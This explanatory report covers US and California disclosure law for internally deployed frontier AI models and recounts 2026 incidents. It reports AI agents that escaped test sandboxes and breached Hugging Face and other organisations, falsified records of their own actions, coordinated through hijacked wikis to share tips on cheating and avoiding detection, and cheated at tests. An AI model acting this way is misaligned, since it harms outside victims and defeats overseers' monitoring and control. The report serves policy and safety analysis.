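# Disclosure of Internally Deployed Frontier AI Models: What the Law Requires and What It Misses

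## What counts as internal deployment?

Internal deployment, or internal use, means running an AI model for work inside the company that developed it, while customers and the public have no access. Release, or external deployment, means giving them access. Staff usually use a new model to write code, run experiments and test safeguards for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can try it, and some models are never released.

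Disclosure law in this area mostly concerns frontier models, which the California and New York statutes define as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount only well-funded companies can afford. Once such a model is on sale, outsiders learn about it without the company's help, because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use provides no such information, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. Yet most legal duties to disclose begin at release. What a company must disclose therefore depends largely on where internal use starts and stops.

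### One model's path

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from Anthropic, is a useful example because Anthropic dated some of the stages. Most of the detail comes from the model's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

The company first trains the model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. During training, it saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at a given point. Anthropic also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which complies with requests that the finished product would refuse. Evaluation begins before training ends. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of the model's behaviour during training, summarised them with tools running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and had researchers read the summaries for signs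 of trouble. For its expert trials on biological weapons, the company used a helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

Staff then begin to use the model. Anthropic had let employees use earlier models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests it ran during training. This time the company worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for 24 hours it kept the model out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks by itself. During that time, a small group ran about a dozen kinds of check, which included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic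 concedes that the checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only after staff had started using the model under monitoring.

Anthropic kept training the model after 24 February while staff used early versions, and it adjusted the training several times because of how the model behaved in that use. Training, evaluation and internal use therefore overlapped, which matters for any rule that assumes a model is finished before anyone uses it.

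Outsiders also had access before the announcement. METR and Epoch AI, which measure what AI models can do, tested the model, as did government bodies concerned with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A few partners tried it in a pilot. News of the model got out in March, when Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

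Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Fortune (2026) listed Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic reported about 50 initial partners and announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

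General release is the last stage. Anthropic did not intend Mythos Preview to reach it, but later released another model in two configurations, one of them for general use. That configuration, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The other, Mythos 5, has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners.

It is not entirely clear whether Mythos Preview counts as "released". In the same system card, Anthropic writes that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners and, in a footnote, that the model "has not been released". If release means giving customers access, the model was released on 7 April, though only narrowly. The purely internal phase may have ended even earlier. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online forum post, argues that earlier access for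 a small set of outside customers might already have counted as public deployment under Anthropic's own safety policy.

Internal use can last much longer than six weeks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before launching it. It also cites an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the internal phase has since become shorter, citing three weeks of testing for GPT-5. But this is thin evidence for a trend, because three weeks is how long METR had access to GPT-5, and OpenAI's own staff may well have had it for longer.

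Other systems stay internal permanently. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own platforms. The start-up Safe Superintelligence plans to have a single product, a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, every model it builds before then will be internal.

### Two definitions and the hard cases

Stix and Pistillo's group, most of whom work at the safety-research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for "access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper define it as "access and usage exclusively within the developing organization". The two definitions are nearly identical, and both would count an employee asking an unreleased model to fix a bug as internal deployment.

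The definitions differ on borderline cases. "For" can include people who act on the company's behalf but are not employees, while "within" suggests that access is limited to the company itself. "And/or" means that access alone is enough, even if nobody has used the system yet. Kwon and Casper also distinguish deployment from development, in which a company builds tools that are not yet operational. They describe a deployed system as one that already performs tasks and generates value.

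Contractors are the clearest example of the first difference. Stix and colleagues say contractors may have access when a model is open to the whole company, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements. They add that a smaller privileged group might include government partners and outside "red teams" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who reviews code at the developer's direction does the developer's work, and it would be odd to call that a release. METR is harder to classify because it forms its own judgement of the model but is not a customer. The distinction matters legally because California's definition of "deploy" depends on access by third parties.

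The two accounts can also differ on whether a safety test with the safeguards switched off is internal deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without guardrails had escaped from such a test and broken into another company's database. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* treats the incident as a case of internal deployment gone wrong. One could argue from Kwon and Casper's account that a model under test is still in development, because nobody is yet using it for ordinary work. Stix and colleagues require only access, so the test is internal deployment on their account. The wider reading suits disclosure better, because a model under test may have powerful tools and no safeguards, and the damage it can do to outsiders does not depend on whether its developer calls the exercise research or work.

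Next, a company may run a released model internally with fewer restrictions than the public version has. A rule that covered only unreleased models would miss this less restricted version. Delaney and colleagues, in their guide written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, count this as internal use. Their scope includes any system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, whether because it is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because its training makes hidden bad behaviour harder to rule out. One new tool or an edited instruction would not be enough to bring a system into scope, but a long run of such changes could be, and internal systems tend to change gradually like this.

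Internal deployment is hardest to delimit when a model helps to build or monitor its successor, as when Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to summarise the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. This is internal deployment under both definitions, and Stix and colleagues expressly allow that AI systems may be among the users of an internal model, or its only users. But the work contributes to another model, so deploying one system becomes hard to separate from developing the next. Kwon and Casper add that a system which calls on other systems, changes the code they depend on and launches training runs has no stable boundary. A company that had to report on "the model" would first have to decide which parts of this arrangement to include.

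### How internal versions differ from released ones

Stix and colleagues described the differences in 2025 but called their account speculative because outsiders had so little evidence. As of late 2026, there is more evidence, most of it from Anthropic.

Released models have safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs. Safeguards can be weaker inside a company because the users are employees and because safeguards often reduce performance somewhat. The same post describes new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that employees could do so before. It also describes extending monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. A company also has less commercial reason to polish a version that no customer will see.

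Permissions differ as well. Customers reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests. An internal model, Kwon and Casper note, may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs. Employees may be able to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells the system always to act in that employee's own interest. Their report found no public evidence of what permissions companies actually gave internal systems, but the Mythos Preview card provides some. Because the model seemed so reliable, Anthropic writes, staff often gave it wider permissions than its predecessors and checked on it less often, which raised the stakes of a mistake.

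Tasks given to internally deployed models range from answering a colleague's question to taking over a self-contained project. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in July 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, by the company's count in June. Kwon and Casper had earlier cited a figure of about 90% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The difference is not evidence of a decline, because the share depends heavily on what one counts. Transformer also reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold over six months.

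The share of code that AI writes also does not measure how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI help (a geometric mean, with a wide spread). But the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, which a better coding assistant does not supply. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed.

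In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. The company looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

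Anthropic's figures are about its own staff and product, and outsiders can't fully check them. Anthropic admits that its most direct evidence, interviews about the source of recent capability gains, is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. The figures also describe a model from spring 2026, and laboratories aim to build much more capable ones. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues argue that detailed reports on the automation of research would give governments an early sign of faster progress.

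### The four features of a disclosure duty

How much a duty to disclose internal use reveals depends on four features:

- what triggers it, which may be an event, such as a release or an accident, or simply a date in the calendar;
- who receives the information;
- what the disclosure must contain;
- whether the public sees it.

California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use, even before a model is released, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Transformer found that the law sets no minimum contents for the summaries, and the public does not see them. System cards, by contrast, are public. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 200 pages, but Anthropic published it on the day of the announcement, after staff had been using the model for six weeks.

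The reporting standard that Delaney and colleagues propose tries to set all four. The main trigger is the internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, or a change that undermines the company's earlier argument that its internal use is safe. The company then has 14 days to update its report, and a quarterly report covers small changes that have added up. The report goes to the regulator. It must cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them, and discuss whether each has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The public would get a redacted summary. The part on employees would stay in a confidential annex, because describing access controls and monitoring could help insiders get around them.

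## What has gone wrong with unreleased models?

Internal use of a model carries three main risks. The model may harm people or companies outside the developer. Someone with access may misuse or steal it. A model that helps with research may introduce errors, by accident or on purpose, that affect later models before anyone notices. In 2026, AI agents harmed outside companies several times. None of the incidents described below involved misuse by insiders, and deliberate sabotage of research is still only a prediction.

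Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that harm to outsiders is like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Insiders are a concern because they have access to unreleased models. Researchers often test helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use a model to organise a large cyberattack or pass its weights to a foreign government. Outside attackers could do the same if they got into the company's systems.

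Sabotage of research would be harder to notice because nobody would have a correct answer to compare the model's work with. A model could alter a few figures, bury an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards dead ends. There is some evidence of related behaviour. Transformer cites a Reuters report that a model used internally at OpenAI left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in any of the 44.

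If OpenAI is right, accidental errors have already carried over from training into a finished model. After the July breach described below, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to cheat had become more common during the run and that the training had reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in later tests.

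### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The agents taking the test were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but from 8 July they had contact with both. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that might help them pass.

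According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and stored files in someone's account on another platform, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

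Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it referred to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". Its August report describes the second model as an internal-only research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that was never intended for release. A few staff had used it for research. The change matters for disclosure because "pre-release" suggests that a system card would have followed, but an internal-only model has no launch to prompt one.

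*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the breach the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. That is nearly right, but about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, although the agents used a test configuration with fewer safeguards than customers get.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, after containing the attack and reporting it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) notes that the company did not know who was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July. California officials later said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory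 reporting.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took that system offline, made some fixes and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

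It is therefore debatable when OpenAI "discovered" the problem. It told the public within a day of making the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, but about eight weeks after the late-May observations. The July date is fairer for the breach itself, which had not happened in May, but the May date is more relevant to whether outsiders could have had any warning.

### What the outside investigators examined

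OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, which ran from 26 June to 13 July, or 18 days. Virtually all the data they reviewed came from the last seven. Redwood Research's copy of the report lists seven agreed questions, covering:

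- which models took part, and whether they were in internal use or only under test;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how far they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed (a question OpenAI asked them to add).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would be scored. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, but they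 could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The chosen dates excluded the activity in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

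Because of these exclusions, the investigation can't establish when OpenAI should have recognised the danger or whether it responded well to what it knew. The public has to rely mostly on the company's own account, which CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped to validate. The outside investigators didn't see that account before publication or check its claims. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

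The researchers' independence was limited in other ways. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

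The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. According to The Decoder, METR considers such access necessary for a thorough investigation, along with staff interviews and a way to search the training data. There were also so many transcripts that the team had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators list this as a limitation because the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

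### The other incidents of 2026

On 20 July, a day before announcing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed a less serious failure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, trained for long tasks, that some staff were already using. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to report its results only in the company's Slack. The model posted them publicly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for that, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenAI paused access after this and other failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

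The post seems to have caused little harm. But Transformer calculated that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose it. In the meantime, the company publicised the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

OpenAI disclosed the next case only after others had. From May, its agents exchanged messages, including tips on cheating at tasks and avoiding detection, on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter reported this for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), drawing on research led by the safety nonprofit Nightingale. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts, on a site that had received some 20 edits in the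 previous decade. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had disclosed relevant incidents and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The Reuters reports do not identify the model, so it could have been an unreleased model or a released one being tested internally.

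On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (2026) that six groups of investigators had each found the activity on more than ten additional sites, with one group counting 23. Reuters could not verify every site and described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Still, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up, and the man who hosts that wiki and five other affected wikis said OpenAI had not contacted him.

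On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so at least one was unreleased. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Mission Local reports that Meta has also publicised unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, but gives no dates or model names.

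*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 4 August 2026) describes two further incidents, both at outside testers. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models from OpenAI and another laboratory in a simulated network with internet access when some of them went beyond the agreed limits. There were 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model whose cybersecurity classifiers had been disabled for the test. It used real outside accounts and services without permission and tried to expose a server to the internet, but AISI found no evidence that this attempt had affected anyone.

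During a test at Irregular, a security-testing company, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that happened to have the same address as a fictional target. OpenAI does not say which model it was. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same test environment.

### How long disclosure took

The delays below are measured from the event to the day the public learned of it and, where the dates allow, also from the day the company discovered it. For the Hugging Face breach, discovery means the day OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents.

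| Incident and model | Event | Company discovered it | Public learned of it | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post: unreleased OpenAI model | By about 11 May | By 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks from event |
| German wiki: OpenAI model not named | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 14 to 18 weeks from start; some weeks from discovery |
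| Three organisations: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model | Tests from April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Up to four months from event |
| Hugging Face: mostly an unreleased OpenAI model, some GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | 20 July | Breach on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days from event to news of the breach, 10 to OpenAI's role; 1 day from discovery |
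| AISI test: GPT-5.6 Sol, released | 25–28 July | 3 August, when AISI told OpenAI | 4 August | OpenAI and AISI | 7 to 10 days from event; 1 day from discovery |
| Irregular test: OpenAI model not named | By 29 July | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August | OpenAI | 6 days from discovery |

OpenAI went public within a week of discovery in the three cases where another organisation already knew that something had happened. It took much longer to disclose the GitHub post, and it acknowledged the wiki activity only after outsiders had exposed it. Companies may disclose quickly when they expect the news to come out anyway. They may also give priority to serious incidents, which would fit the Hugging Face breach but doesn't explain why OpenAI disclosed the AISI incident, which did no known damage, a day after hearing of it.

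Six incidents, five of them from one company, are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the other developers' silence did not mean they had none. The table omits any incident that a company has kept secret, so the true delays are probably longer than those shown.

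## Does US federal law require disclosure of unreleased models?

No federal statute requires an AI company to disclose that it has an unreleased model, what the model can do, or how staff use it. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in the September Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies also have no broad duty to disclose alarming capabilities or deceptive behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Congress is considering bills that would create such a duty.

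General laws covering investors, personal data, cyberattacks and consumer protection can still apply to AI companies, as they do to other businesses. But each applies only after a particular kind of damage or a misleading statement, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months without either.

### Securities law and Anthropic's listing

A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide whether it is material without unreasonable delay. The filing is public and must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

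The rule applied to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic during the incidents of spring and summer 2026, because both were private companies. It now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It had submitted confidential paperwork for a listing by early June (Associated Press, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it will be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years.

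Anthropic's listing changes less than one might expect, partly because the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. If a spy stole an unreleased model's weights from Anthropic, that would clearly qualify. If an Anthropic model escaped from a test and damaged another company's network, the definition would fit poorly, because the event would have passed through Anthropic's systems but endangered the other company's.

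A model that takes over its developer's own servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, is a closer case, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the event was unauthorised, because the company itself had started the agents. Discovering in testing that a model deceives its supervisors or could help someone build a weapon is not a cybersecurity incident.

Materiality is the other obstacle. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Compensating a small company for a break-in would barely affect those figures. But investors also care about indirect costs. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Reuters'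 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) took this account from the company's prospectus. A security breach involving an internal model could easily be material if it seemed likely to provoke a similar order.

Listed companies also have to describe their main risks to investors. Anthropic's filing for the offering devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Investors learn from this that internal use can be dangerous, but a company can give such warnings without identifying any particular unreleased model or describing what that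 model has done.

Securities law does limit how vague a company can be. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the misleading-statements provision of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, but that a half-truth can. A federal appeals court had applied similar reasoning in 2021, when it revived a suit by shareholders who accused Alphabet of warning that data-security problems might occur when it already knew of one. Anthropic could face the same kind of claim if it warned investors that a model might break into another company's systems while concealing that one had. This gives Anthropic a much stronger reason to disclose serious incidents than it gives OpenAI, which is a private company.

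### Data breaches and critical infrastructure

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. No general federal law does the same, as Merken and Scarcella note, but some federal laws cover particular industries, including healthcare and finance. These laws apply whether or not the model involved in a breach has been released. If an internal model leaked its developer's customer records, the developer would have to notify those customers.

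But most incidents involving an internal model expose no personal information. Model weights, source code and worrying test results generally don't count as personal information. And the duty to notify falls on the organisation that held the data. If a model breaks into another company, that company has to work out what was taken and notify its own users. The developer usually owes no notice under these laws, even though it has the agents' logs and may know far more about what happened.

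A broader federal duty to report cyberattacks is close to taking effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the duty starts only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the implementing rules. CISA published a draft in April 2024. It then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. After missing another target in September, it sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

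Under the draft, companies in 16 sectors would have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. Information technology is one of those sectors, and the draft exempts only smaller companies, so the large AI developers would probably be covered. CISA could also subpoena a company that failed to report. The details may still change. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests that CISA's public meetings in June offer clues to how it will settle the main open questions.

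CIRCIA would make some incidents with unreleased models reportable, because its reporting duty doesn't depend on whether a model has been released. An incident counts if it actually endangers an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority and with substantial effects. An agent that disabled a large part of its developer's network might meet that test, but a failed escape attempt or a model lying to its supervisors would not. As with the breach laws, the duty falls on the company that suffers the incident, so a developer whose model attacked someone else could leave the report to the victim. Reports would go to CISA, not to the public.

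### Misleading statements about safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under consumer protection law. Merken and Scarcella say that this could include concealing known dangers to misrepresent how safe an AI system is, or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. Suppose a developer advertised that its agents could never leave their test environment, but its staff knew they had. The FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if the agents ran on an unreleased model, provided the claim mattered to customers.

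A company that says nothing about its internal models faces much less legal risk from the FTC. In a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel from the tank, the FTC decided that simply staying silent about a hazard was not deceptive, but it found the company's failure to warn customers unfair. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. Because consumers do not use internal models, the FTC would have to show that the harm reached them in some other way, such as through stolen data.

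Relying on deception law can penalise openness, because a developer that publishes detailed claims about how it monitors internal models exposes itself to FTC scrutiny that it could avoid by publishing nothing. The law makes voluntary disclosures more reliable, but it doesn't lead developers to make more of them.

### The reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

For a little over a year, the federal government had a policy of requiring reports on models before release. In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop the most powerful general-purpose models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

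Companies had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure that California and New York now use. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

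The reporting requirement applied when a company was training a model or planned to train one, whether or not it ever released the model. OpenAI's internal-only prototype, which carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, would probably have been reportable long before the attack if it had exceeded the threshold. The order covered how companies built, protected and tested their models, but it did not specifically require them to report what employees used the models for, what permissions the models had inside the company, or whether anything had gone wrong during internal use. It also did not provide for public access to the reports.

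The Biden White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the bureau each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions from the bureau. At the time, the bureau knew of no more than 15 companies that would have to report.

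The rule never took effect because Commerce did not finalise it. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump could end the duty without Congress because Biden had created it without new legislation.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

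The federal government still sees some models before the public does because companies voluntarily share them. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

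These agreements allow the government to examine models while they are still internal. But they are written on the assumption that the model will be released, and it isn't clear that a company would have to offer one it never planned to release. A company can also decline to cooperate without breaking any law.

The centre is in a weak position to ask for more. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The public currently learns little from its tests. Two former officials told the news agency that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the centre to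 soften its findings, while others think it could bring more influence and money.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who checked those controls could learn a good deal about unreleased models, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

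The accord might still have some indirect legal effect through the FTC, which has often treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. The FTC could try the same argument against a company that advertised that it followed the accord but secretly didn't. Whether the argument succeeded would depend on how specific the promise was and whether it mattered to consumers.

### The White House demand for incident reports

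In October the administration went further and said reporting incidents was mandatory. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

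The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A few days later, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

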